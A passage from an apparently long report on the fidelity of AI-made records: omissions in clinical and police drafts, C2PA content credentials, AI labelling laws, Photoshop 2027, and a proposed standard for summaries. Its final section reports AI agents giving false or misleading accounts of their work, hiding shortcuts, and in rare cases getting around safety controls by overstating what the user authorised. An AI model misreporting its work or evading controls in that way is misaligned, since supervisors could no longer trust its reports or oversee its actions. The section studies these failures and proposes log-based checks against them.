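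This was a small simulation, and doctors may well catch more errors in clinical notes, since a doctor who has just seen a patient knows more than one answering a message. But it still shows that doctors don't reliably catch errors in fluent drafts, even when that is their job.

Invented sentences are easier to catch than missing ones because they are on the page. A reader who sees "the client has considered suicide" can compare it with what she remembers and object. If the client did mention suicide and the draft left it out, she has to recall it unprompted or replay the recording, which takes about as long as the conversation did and cancels the time the tool was supposed to save. A study of faulty AI police reports by Spearing and colleagues suggests that the draft may also change what she remembers.

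The difference matters because major omissions already outnumber major inventions, by 286 to 84 in Asgari's 450 notes. Suppose, using made-up rates, that reviewers had caught two-thirds of these inventions but only a fifth of the omissions. That would leave 28 inventions and 229 omissions, raising omissions from 77% to 89% of major errors. Review would make the notes better, but most of the remaining major errors would be the kind that is hardest to notice later.

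Some 2026 studies of AI scribes probably undercount omissions because they rely on clinicians to notice them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked a random selection of their own notes. They reported that inventions and omissions were infrequent, and considered the tool safe as long as someone examined every note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors marked draft notes of their own consultations for inventions, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias. Asgari's team avoided the problem by comparing notes with transcripts line by line, but few clinics could do that every day.

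Axon lets departments insert into drafts obvious errors that officers must remove before filing the report. This shows whether an officer has read the text, but not whether he compared it with what happened, because anyone can spot an absurd sentence without having been there.

Before opening the draft, a reviewer could write down the three or four most important points and then look for each one. Software could also list the parts of the transcript that the draft left out, so that the reviewer can recognise omissions without having to recall them. *For the record* reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians wrote together with AI. That fits the idea that taking part in the writing helps, though approval is not the same as accuracy.

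California's stored drafts could provide better evidence than any simulation. Researchers could take a random sample of cases, check each first draft against the footage, and count how many of its errors remain in the signed report. Counting omissions separately from inventions would let them measure the difference in how often each goes uncorrected.

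## Can labels and edit histories show what was changed?

Labels on AI-edited photographs, like California's notice on AI-assisted police reports, don't show which parts AI changed. An edit history should show more, and a technical standard for such histories already exists. But Adobe's Photoshop, which many news photographers use, attaches only the label automatically, so photographers have to switch on the full history themselves.

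### How Content Credentials work

The standard behind Content Credentials is the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard and then crops it on a computer:

1. The camera writes a few statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time.
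2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the statements. Changing even one pixel would produce a different code, so the hash ties the statements to this exact file.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is, usually that of the company that made the device or software.
4. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing software writes a second record. This lists the actions, using standard terms for operations such as cropping and colour adjustment. It also names the earlier file as an "ingredient", keeps the camera's record, and may include a small copy of the uncropped picture. The software then adds a new hash and signs.
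5. Anyone who receives the file can open it in an inspection tool, which recalculates the hash and checks the signatures.

If someone then alters the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the inspection tool reports a problem. The program may also drop the record. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026) describes the design as tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

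A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* gives the example of pointing a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. The camera will correctly certify that it took the picture. A staged scene would pass the same way, and skilled attackers can also build records that contain false statements.

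Losing the record is a more common problem. Messaging apps and social media sites often recompress uploaded pictures or delete their metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. Law firms can also lose the record when they convert evidence for review and stamp page numbers on it. Brandon Epstein, a forensics specialist quoted by ComplexDiscovery, says that a missing record proves nothing by itself, because few people use the standard yet.

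Developers are trying to make lost records recoverable. They can hide a watermark in the pixels or store a "fingerprint" of the picture in a database, so that software can match a stripped copy to its record.

### The vocabulary for AI pictures

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a list of terms for how a picture came into being. Software can put them in a C2PA record or in an ordinary metadata field, which has no signature and which anyone can edit. These are the most relevant:

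| IPTC term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A digital camera recorded it |
| computationalCapture | A device combined several frames, as many phones do |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm corrected it, for instance by removing noise |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone edited it with generative AI, for instance by filling in an area |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI made all of it |

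The fourth term covers both a photograph from which generative fill removed a speck of dust and one to which it added a missile. The IPTC vocabulary identifies the editing method, so it can't distinguish between the two.

### What the law requires

In 2026, the European Union and California began requiring AI-made media to be marked in a form that software can read. The EU's requirement is in Article 50 of its AI Act. California's is in the California AI Transparency Act, which the state amended as recently as 30 September.

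| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with amendments from 30 September |
| Covers | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Exempt edits | Help with standard editing, or edits that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning | A fixed list of "minor modifications" |
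| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |

The EU's grace period for older systems, described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ended on 2 December, so the marking duty now covers them too. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

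The amended California law (text in CalMatters, 2026) applies to companies of any size, while the August version covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The amendment also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label and extended hidden marking from media that an AI system creates to media that it alters. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip records that meet the standard. Camera and phone makers have until 2028 to build in marking.

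The EU exception depends partly on whether an edit changes the meaning (the Act's word is "semantics"). This is close to a test of whether the change is material, and regulators will have to apply it case by case. California's exception instead lists exempt operations, including cropping, resizing, sharpening, and changes to brightness, contrast or colour. A list is easier to apply, for the same reasons that newsroom codes ban particular kinds of edit.

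California's list of exempt edits is a poor guide to risk, however. If someone removes a blemish with a generative tool, the tool's maker must mark the picture. Sharpening is exempt, and the law does not distinguish a formula that strengthens edges from a model that invents detail. Olivia Reingold asked ChatGPT only to "brighten and sharpen" her photograph of a handbag and shoes, and both operations are exempt. A court might well decide that ChatGPT went beyond sharpening when it redrew the shoes, but the law's wording leaves room for the opposite argument.

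### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

Adobe released Photoshop 2027, version 28.0, on 10 November 2026. Adobe (2026) lists tools that add light sources to a finished photograph, edit a whole picture from a written instruction, enlarge a picture with generated detail, and move the people in a picture to fit its new shape. The tool for removing objects can now also remove their shadows and reflections, as well as smoke.

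Two weeks later *The New York Times* emailed its contributing photographers and told them not to use version 28.0.0 or later updates of the program on its assignments for the time being. The paper's reason, as quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), was that AI features operate "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated." A photographer posted the email on Threads, *The Verge* reported it on 24 November, and a *Times* spokesperson confirmed it.

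Januschewsky (2026), a designer who has used Adobe's software since 1991, explains in *Photoshop 2027* how someone could use generative AI by accident. If a photographer drags the crop frame beyond the edge of the picture, Photoshop can fill the new area with invented scenery, depending on a toolbar setting. Straightening a crooked horizon can leave empty corners that need filling in the same way. A photographer who follows the codes would never extend a picture on purpose, but might extend one by accident while making a crop that every code allows.

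Adobe's labels come from a separate system that predates Photoshop 2027. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) describes their gradual introduction across its products during August. According to Adobe's FAQ, its apps attach C2PA data whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool. The data may include the app, the AI model, the date and time, and whether AI made the whole picture or modified it. Features that use older, non-generative AI don't trigger the label. Adobe adds nothing visible to the picture and leaves social media sites and search engines to decide what to show. Users can't switch the data off because, according to Adobe, the new laws don't allow it.

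Photoshop's fuller edit history is a separate option that records changes only after the user turns it on, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a digest of press reports and Adobe documents by the anoni.net community. When a user of Lightroom, another Adobe program, complained that the AI label stayed on exported photographs even with Content Credentials turned off, a forum moderator replied that this was by design. A photograph can therefore carry an AI label without the detailed history that might explain the edit.

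Several users have complained that the label stays after they delete the AI-made layer. Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI* (2026) reports that basic blemish retouching in the new version triggers the label, citing a test by DIY Photography. Barlark is written by an AI model, so its report is weak evidence, though it fits the other complaints.

According to Januschewsky, Adobe had not answered reporters' questions by 26 November. Neither Januschewsky's article nor the anoni.net digest, both dated 4 December, mentions a later reply. An obvious request would be for a complete list of the tools that trigger the label, which Januschewsky looked for but did not find.

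Without that list, banning the whole version is understandable but solves only part of the problem. Photoshop 2026 has fewer generative tools, but using them can add the same labels. The *Times* could instead ask photographers to check each file with an inspection tool before sending it, and to explain any label by supplying the capture file, as entrants to the World Press Photo contest already do. That would also catch an accidental extension in any version.

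The *Times*'s objection to software that hides when it is generating content is consistent with wanting honest records. The dispute is still a little awkward for the paper, which in 2019 was a founding partner of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the project that Content Credentials grew out of. Secchi (2026), in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027*, writes as a photographer that a picture editor should be able to ask what he changed and get a straight answer, which he can't give if he doesn't know.

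### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling pictures "Made with AI" when it found C2PA or IPTC markers in them or when users said they had used AI. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with cameras. TechCrunch reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had complained about the label on a basketball picture he had taken some 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

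Meta changed the label to "AI info" on 1 July. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it in plain view for pictures it detected as wholly generated.

The first change was an improvement, because "made" was false for a retouched photograph. The second reduced false alarms but made the label less visible in the cases that most need a warning. Under this policy, a fully generated picture of a cat in a spacesuit would have had the prominent label. The enhanced frame of Alex Pretti's death was an edited photograph, so a reader would have had to open a menu to learn that AI had altered it, assuming the file still had its marker.

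### What an AI label catches and what it misses

The table compares several edits by whether an automatic AI label would apply and whether the edit would change what viewers conclude.

| Edit | AI label | Changes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a blemish with a generative tool | Yes | Rarely |
| Enhancing a blurry frame until a phone looks like a gun | Yes, if the tool writes labels | Yes |
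| Cropping a knife out of the *Mavi Marmara* photograph | No | Yes |
| Joining two parts of a speech fifty minutes apart | No | Yes |
| Darkening a suspect's face with ordinary controls | No | Possibly |

The edits in the first row also make the label less useful for detecting those in the second. Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 photographs, and photographers have used a generative tool to remove dust from 50 of them and to add a weapon to one. All 51 have the label, so 98% of the labelled pictures would mislead nobody. An editor who checks the labels for a month will probably stop taking them seriously before the picture with the added weapon arrives.

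The misses are harder to fix because a misleading crop needs no AI. Even the full C2PA history would list only "cropped", which is true of a large share of news pictures. The record can also contain a small copy of the earlier version, which would help because a reader could compare the two frames and perhaps spot the knife. But the copy may be too small to show it, and a newsroom may have good reasons to withhold the uncropped picture, such as protecting a child at its edge.

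The absence of a label is also an unreliable guide, because makers differ in what they attach. ComplexDiscovery reports that when the California law took effect, the news site Tech Times could find neither Content Credentials nor a pixel watermark in pictures from the image generator Midjourney. A picture generated entirely by AI could therefore arrive without a label while a retouched photograph had one, though this doesn't prove that Midjourney broke the law.

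### How readers interpret labels

A label can tell people how a picture was made or warn them that it may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Labeling AI-Generated Content* and argue that the two aims call for different labels. Readers seem to confuse the two.

A label's wording affects what people take it to mean. For *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various terms described. People applied "AI generated" to AI-made content whether or not it was misleading, which is how a label about method should work. They associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" more with deception.

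However, people can understand a label and still trust the content less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines, even when they were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". In a second experiment, they traced the effect to people's assumption that AI had written the headline with no human involvement. If people read labels on photographs the same way, some will think a label for removing a dust spot means that AI invented the scene, which supports the *Times*'s worry about its readers' trust. The result may not apply to photographs, though, because the study tested only headlines and participants could not see an original.

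Full histories have a similar problem. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with information about the pictures' origins and edits. The information often made participants doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed a composite. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest pictures because they confused the record's credibility with the picture's. Ordinary uploading can damage a record, so showing a warning for every broken record would probably make people distrust many genuine photographs.

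Labels on some pictures could also make a misleading crop without a label seem more credible. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. That experiment used warnings about falsehood, so AI labels might have a weaker effect.

A label may not protect viewers' memory either. The edited pictures in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment were labelled, but a viewer who reads "AI-enhanced image" still can't tell which part to ignore.

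### What a history for words would contain

A transcript suits an edit history well, because cleaning it up consists of separate changes to a first draft. For the witness who said, "I, um, I seen him Tues-- Wednesday," the history of an edited transcript might look like this:

| Time in recording | Change | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Deleted "um" and a repeated "I" | Cleanup software |
| 14:03 | Changed "seen" to "saw" | Human editor |
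| 14:04 | Deleted "Tues--" | Cleanup software |
| 14:05 | Added "on" | Human editor |

A lawyer could read this in seconds, notice that the witness nearly said Tuesday, and play the recording from 14:04. The history would also need to include the recording's hash, to prove which file the transcript came from, and the speech recogniser's name and version.

The history begins with the speech recogniser's first draft, so it can't show mistakes in that draft. If the recogniser invented a "yeah" during a silence, the history would have no entry for it, though a reviewer could still use the timestamps to find the silence in the recording. A photograph's edit history has the same limit if it starts with the phone's saved file, because it leaves out whatever the phone did while merging frames.

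Summaries are harder, because a language model doesn't edit its source line by line. It writes new text, so a list of deletions would cover nearly the whole document. A useful history would probably contain:

- the title, date and hash of every source document
- the model, its version and the instructions it received
- for each sentence, the passages that support it
- the parts of the source that no sentence draws on
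- any changes a person made afterwards, with a name

Even the first item would expose some errors, such as Copilot's reliance on a 2006 article about a vaccine trial. Only the fourth item addresses omissions. In the warehouse example, it would let the investigator's client see that nothing in the summary came from the pages about the faulty heater. But a short summary leaves most of a long report unused, so the client would still have to find the heater pages in a long list.

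The third item can be wrong, because a model that misreads a source can also link to the wrong passage. A signature would prove that the link was there when the software produced the summary, but a person or a separate checking program would have to read the passage to see whether it supports the sentence.

Such a record may also fail to reach readers. The EU's marking duty covers text, but plain text has no place for metadata, so copying a paragraph into an email loses its edit history. Under a separate part of Article 50, people who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. This exception is reasonable for a newsroom that checks its copy properly, but the law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor who approves a summary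 without opening the source could therefore remove the reader's only warning.

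## What should a fidelity standard for AI tools require?

Newsroom codes are the obvious model for a standard covering AI tools, because editors have argued over them in public for more than thirty years. But four of the codes' assumptions hold less well for AI tools: that an editor can do the job without removing anything important, that a wrong edit is somebody's choice, that one person edits one record at a time, and that the person responsible has something to lose.

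### Testing the newsroom model

A two-hour public hearing contains roughly 18,000 words, so a 150-word summary leaves out more than 99% of them. A rule against removing content would forbid the summary. The ban on additions still works, since a summary can be useful without facts from outside its source. For removals, the rule on cropping is a better precedent because it allows extraneous content to be removed.

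The newsroom approach to intent is harder to apply to AI tools. Newsrooms punish an edit whatever the photographer meant by it, but the threat of dismissal deters only people who can choose not to make the edit. A speech recogniser that invents a "yeah" during a silence makes no such choice, and neither does the officer who fails to notice it. However, a laboratory can run a transcription tool on a thousand recordings and count its mistakes before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a photographer will one day erase a foot.

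That testing is necessary because AI tools are used on so many records. If a tool makes a material error in one summary out of 1,000, and organisations use it for two million records a year, it will produce 2,000 misleading records. A clerk who handles 500 summaries a year will see one about every two years and probably take it for a fluke. Only someone who sees results from many users could spot the pattern. Comparing the work of two human transcribers exposes mistakes because they tend to mishear different words, but two copies of the same tool may make the same mistake. After *The Blade* caught Allan Detrich altering photographs, it could search the 947 pictures he had submitted that year. A similar search for a faulty AI tool would have to cover every record produced by the faulty version, which is possible only if each record names the version used.

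When Narciso Contreras erased a video camera, the Associated Press knew whom to blame. An AI-drafted record usually has three candidates, and each controls something different:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its testing and its default settings | Error rates worse than the published ones, and known faults it kept from customers |
| Organisation that deploys the tool | Which tasks the tool does, what is stored, how long reviewers get | Using the tool for untested tasks, deleting the source, leaving no time for review |
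| Person who signs or publishes | What goes out under their name | Approving a record without opening the source |

Blame should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the error. This would protect a social worker whose employer gave her three minutes to check a draft, but not Olivia Reingold, who had the original photograph of the shoes and could have compared it with ChatGPT's version before posting. Apple both made the software that summarised news alerts and put it on people's phones, and no person approved the results, so only Apple could sensibly answer for the false alert about Luigi Mangione.

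### Existing proposals

For news, the most detailed proposal is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study of AI answers. It asks for accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and sources that a reader can check. It requires quotations to contain the speaker's exact words in the same order. Under the toolkit, an answer fails if it leaves out details "in a way that renders the answer inaccurate or misleading."

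One of the toolkit's examples shows why omissions need their own rule. ChatGPT wrote that researchers had analysed 219 extreme weather events in 2024 and that climate change had intensified 25 of them. It left out the source's statement that only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. A reader would think climate change had intensified 11% of the events, but the share was 86% among those with enough data. Both numbers in the answer are correct, so a claim-by-claim check could well pass it.

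The toolkit judges answers against the truth as well as against their sources. This approach suits news better than evidence. The toolkit faults Copilot for giving NATO 30 members, although Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 article. Someone who asks a chatbot about NATO today wants the current number, 32, but a summary of that article should keep the 30.

News publishers have turned some of these ideas into demands. In May 2025 the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers issued five principles, which media associations in several regions endorsed, according to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). A later campaign, Facts In : Facts Out, states them more bluntly, starting with "No consent – no content" (FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*). Only one of the five is mainly about fidelity, requiring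 that people can see and check the original source behind AI output. The others concern permission, fair recognition of the value of news, a diversity of sources, and talks with technology companies. An AI company could pay for an article and still misquote it. The principles also carry no penalties, which may be why the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism.

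The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on generative AI in 2024. The guidance lists "confabulation", meaning false content stated with confidence, among the risks, and advises organisations to set minimum performance thresholds before they approve a system. It lets organisations choose their own thresholds, which is understandable in guidance for every industry, but an organisation could set a very low threshold and still follow the advice.

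The most useful model is Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a US federal court may admit a summary as evidence of the contents of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that party to produce them in court.

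Before the current version of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* took effect on 1 December 2024, some courts told juries that summaries of records were not evidence, and others required all the underlying records to be admitted first. The drafters' note to the rule rejects both views, because the summary may be the only thing the jury examines. For the same reason, a judge may exclude a summary that does not accurately reflect the records or that argues a case.

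A companion rule, Rule 107, covers charts and diagrams that only help jurors understand other evidence. These aids are not evidence, according to a report to the Judicial Conference (2023), the policy-making body of the federal courts. A judge can allow one unless dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its educational value. It normally stays out of the jury room but must enter the court record when practicable (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, 2024).

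Together the two rules distinguish summaries by how they are used, which works well for AI. A summary at the top of a document that the reader will go on to read is an aid, so minor flaws are tolerable. If people read the summary instead of the document, it is a substitute and has to be reliable and come with access to the source. AI products often blur this distinction. Apple treats its headline summaries as aids when it warns that summarising may change a headline's meaning, but someone glancing at a locked phone reads the summary as the news. A medical note becomes a substitute once the clinic deletes the audio, and the access that Rule 1006 requires is then impossible.

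Outside court, Rule 1006 on summaries has the same weakness as Rule 106 on excerpts, because there is usually no opposing party with a reason to check the summary against the original documents.

### Three ways to write the standard

A standard could list the permitted operations, forbid material changes, or set a maximum error rate.

Newsroom codes and California's marking law use lists, which are easy to check and, for AI tools, can be enforced by software. A cleanup tool that can only delete fillers can never change "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", whereas testing a less restricted tool can show only that such a change is rare. But a list that permits cropping would allow the crop that removed the knife from the *Mavi Marmara* photograph. Lists are close to useless for summaries, because summarising is mainly rewriting, and a list that permits rewriting permits almost anything.

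A ban on material changes covers the changes readers care about, and it works for pictures, transcripts and summaries. American libel law uses a version of this test, as does the EBU toolkit, which calls a problem significant if it could materially mislead the user. But somebody has to judge every record, and people disagree. World Press Photo's juries have been much stricter about toning in some years than in others, and a tool that writes thousands of summaries a day won't have a jury. What counts as material can also change later. It hardly matters which councillor arrived late to a meeting until someone disputes whether enough members were present to vote. An organisation can make the test more manageable by writing down beforehand which questions people will need to answer from a record, though it will not think of all of them.

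An error ceiling sets the highest acceptable rate of material errors, with a lower limit where mistakes do more harm. One misleading summary in 20 might be tolerable for podcast descriptions, but one in 1,000 could be too many for child-protection files. This design suits software best because it doesn't depend on intent and it puts pressure on the developer, who can fix the fault for everyone. It also allows a fair comparison with people. If clerks write misleading summaries 3% of the time and the tool does so 1% of the time, banning the tool for being imperfect would make the records worse. The EBU asks developers to publish their results regularly, which is a step towards a ceiling, but it does not set a maximum error rate.

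The moral objection to a ceiling is that a low average error rate doesn't help the person whose file is wrong. A council can't reasonably tell a mother that the error in her case was within tolerance, so a ceiling needs to come with a right to have errors corrected.

Low error ceilings also take a lot of work to verify. If a tool's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen records is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be 5% or less, so n must be about 3/p. For a ceiling of one in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 records and find no errors. At three hours per check, that is 9,000 hours, or roughly five years' work for one person. Automatic judges are faster, but those used in Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark make far too many mistakes to confirm a rate of 0.1%. A large developer could afford to have people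 do the checks for each major release, but a town council couldn't.

These designs can work together because each can apply to a different party. The list can limit what the software is able to do, the ban on material changes can apply to the person who signs, and the ceiling can apply to the company selling the tool. The list should be the main safeguard for edits made up of separate operations, such as toning a photograph or cleaning a transcript. Crops and summaries need the ban and the ceiling.

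### One hearing, three records

Suppose a council films a two-hour hearing on whether to reopen a footbridge. It uses AI tools to produce a cropped photograph, a clean verbatim transcript and a 150-word summary for its website. The main witness, an engineer, says, "I'd, um, I'd say the bridge is un-- is safe for walkers, I think, once they replace the north cable."

The best photograph shows the engineer speaking while the contractor's lawyer, at the left edge, hands her a note. The web page needs a square picture. Cropping out the ceiling and an empty chair would be fine, but the lawyer should stay in, because the contractor stands to gain if the bridge reopens, and a fair viewer who saw the note might ask who was helping the engineer with her answers. If the note had nothing to do with her answers, the caption can explain that. An automatic cropping tool would probably centre her face and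 lose the note, so a person has to compare the cropped picture with the original.

In the transcript, software may delete the "um" and the repeated "I'd". The "un--" is a false start, but she may have been about to say "unsafe", so the software should stop at every cut-off word and ask a person. That person should keep this one, as a US federal court reporter would. The "I think" should also stay.

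The summary can't include everything, so before opening the AI draft the clerk lists what it must contain: the decision, the vote, the engineer's condition about the cable, and the main objection. Clerks can overlook things, so the council could also let one speaker from each side add a point. "The engineer told councillors that the bridge is safe" fails because it omits her condition, even though nearly every word comes from her evidence. "The engineer thought the bridge would be safe for walkers after repairs to the north cable" is better but slightly wrong, because she said the cable needs replacing.

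| | Photograph | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Cropping unimportant edges, minor toning | Deleting fillers and repeated words | Rewording and leaving things out, if the source supports every claim and no listed point is missing |
| Fails | Cropping out the note, generating extra background | Deleting "un--" or "I think", correcting grammar | Dropping the condition or the doubt, adding outside facts |
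| Disclose | The crop, with a link to the full frame | The style, the tool and a link to the recording | That AI drafted it, who checked it, and the time in the recording that supports each claim |
| Keep | The capture file | The recording, the first draft and a list of deletions | The recording, the first draft, the model version and the clerk's list |
| Who checks | A colleague who has seen the full frame and did not make the crop | A program for the word order, then a clerk for cut-off words, votes, figures and safety claims | Someone who attended the hearing, working from the list |

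The program compares the cleaned transcript only with the speech recogniser's draft, which may be wrong, so the clerk has to listen to the recording of the passages that matter most. The council should keep the drafts for as long as it keeps the minutes, since a dispute about the bridge could begin years later.

These checks would be excessive for a hearing about flower beds. The council could publish the recording, describe the AI summary as a guide to it, and skip most of the checks. The summary would be an aid, like a chart under Rule 107. Most residents will read only the summary of the bridge hearing, so it should meet the stricter standard.

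The council can't establish its tool's error rate by itself. If a clerk checks 20 random summaries and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A check that small would expose a terrible tool but could miss a mediocre one. The council should ask the developer for error rates measured on public meetings, with inventions and omissions counted separately. It should also report every error it finds to the developer, because only the developer can see whether other councils have had the same problem.

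### When an AI agent reports on its own work

Dozens of people attended the hearing and could object to a bad summary, but an AI agent often works with nobody watching. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. When it finishes, it writes a short report for the person supervising it, summarising the log of everything it did. That log may run to thousands of lines, and the supervisor handed over the task partly to avoid reading that much.

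*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a way to check a coding agent's reports against its log. The reviewer collects every statement about what the agent did, what works and what it verified, including statements in its notes on code changes, and looks for two faults. A material omission is a report that claims success but leaves out a failure that appears in the log. An unsupported claim is a statement that the agent did something, such as run a test, when the log shows it did not.

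Developers have found both faults in their own models. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. In its reports to users, the model also often left out or played down shortcuts that it had described as cheating in its reasoning.

Anthropic measured how often models wrote dishonest summaries of a coding session in which tests failed and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and risks.

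This is a big improvement, but these rates apply only to sessions that went wrong. A supervisor wants to know how likely a report of success is to be false, which also depends on how often the agent fails. The table assumes that the agent reports every real success correctly and that every dishonest summary claims success.

| Failures that the agent reports as successes | False reports of success if 10% of tasks fail | False reports of success if 50% fail |
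|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Fable 5) | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.8% | 39.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row the report is worthless, because the supervisor would have known the chance of failure without reading it. This happened in an experiment described in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*. Across 160 runs, the agent reported every failure as a success, even when it had undone its own work. Separate software caught the failures by checking the result against a condition that the experimenter had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. This was one person's experiment, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

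Progress on one kind of honesty does not guarantee progress on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complies when instructed to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. In rare cases, the model also got around safety controls during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

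Any published rate should count misleading reports as well as false ones. If an agent deletes the one test that fails and reports that all tests pass, the report is literally true but misleading. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier system card, states that Anthropic's definition of honesty covers false impressions created by framing, omission or technically true statements, which would include this report.

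A standard should treat an agent's report as an aid to reading the log and never as a substitute for it. For work that matters, this would mean:

- The supervisor fixes the test of success before the task starts, and separate software applies it.
- Ordinary software, not the agent, lists the files changed, the tests run, the commands that failed and the permissions used.
- The organisation stores the log where the agent can't edit it.
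- A person or a different model compares the report with the log, looking especially for failures that the report leaves out.
- The developer publishes the share of failures that its agents report as successes. The share of all reports that are wrong would look better simply because the tasks were easy.

If a failure still gets through, the supervisor should answer for it only if the organisation provided the log and enough time to use it.

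Software can't judge success at many tasks, such as writing a fair literature review. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its November model, Mythos 5.2, tends to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A log of the agent's actions wouldn't expose this, because it doesn't show whether an idea is good. For such tasks, the supervisor has to read some of the work.

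Checking logs is also imperfect. NIST used an analysis tool to search the logs of old agent tests for cheating. People confirmed each reported case, but NIST warned that the tool might have missed others. Within a log, a test result recorded by ordinary software is more reliable evidence than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's September system card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains. A reviewer who finds no mention of a shortcut in the reasoning should still check the commands the agent ran.
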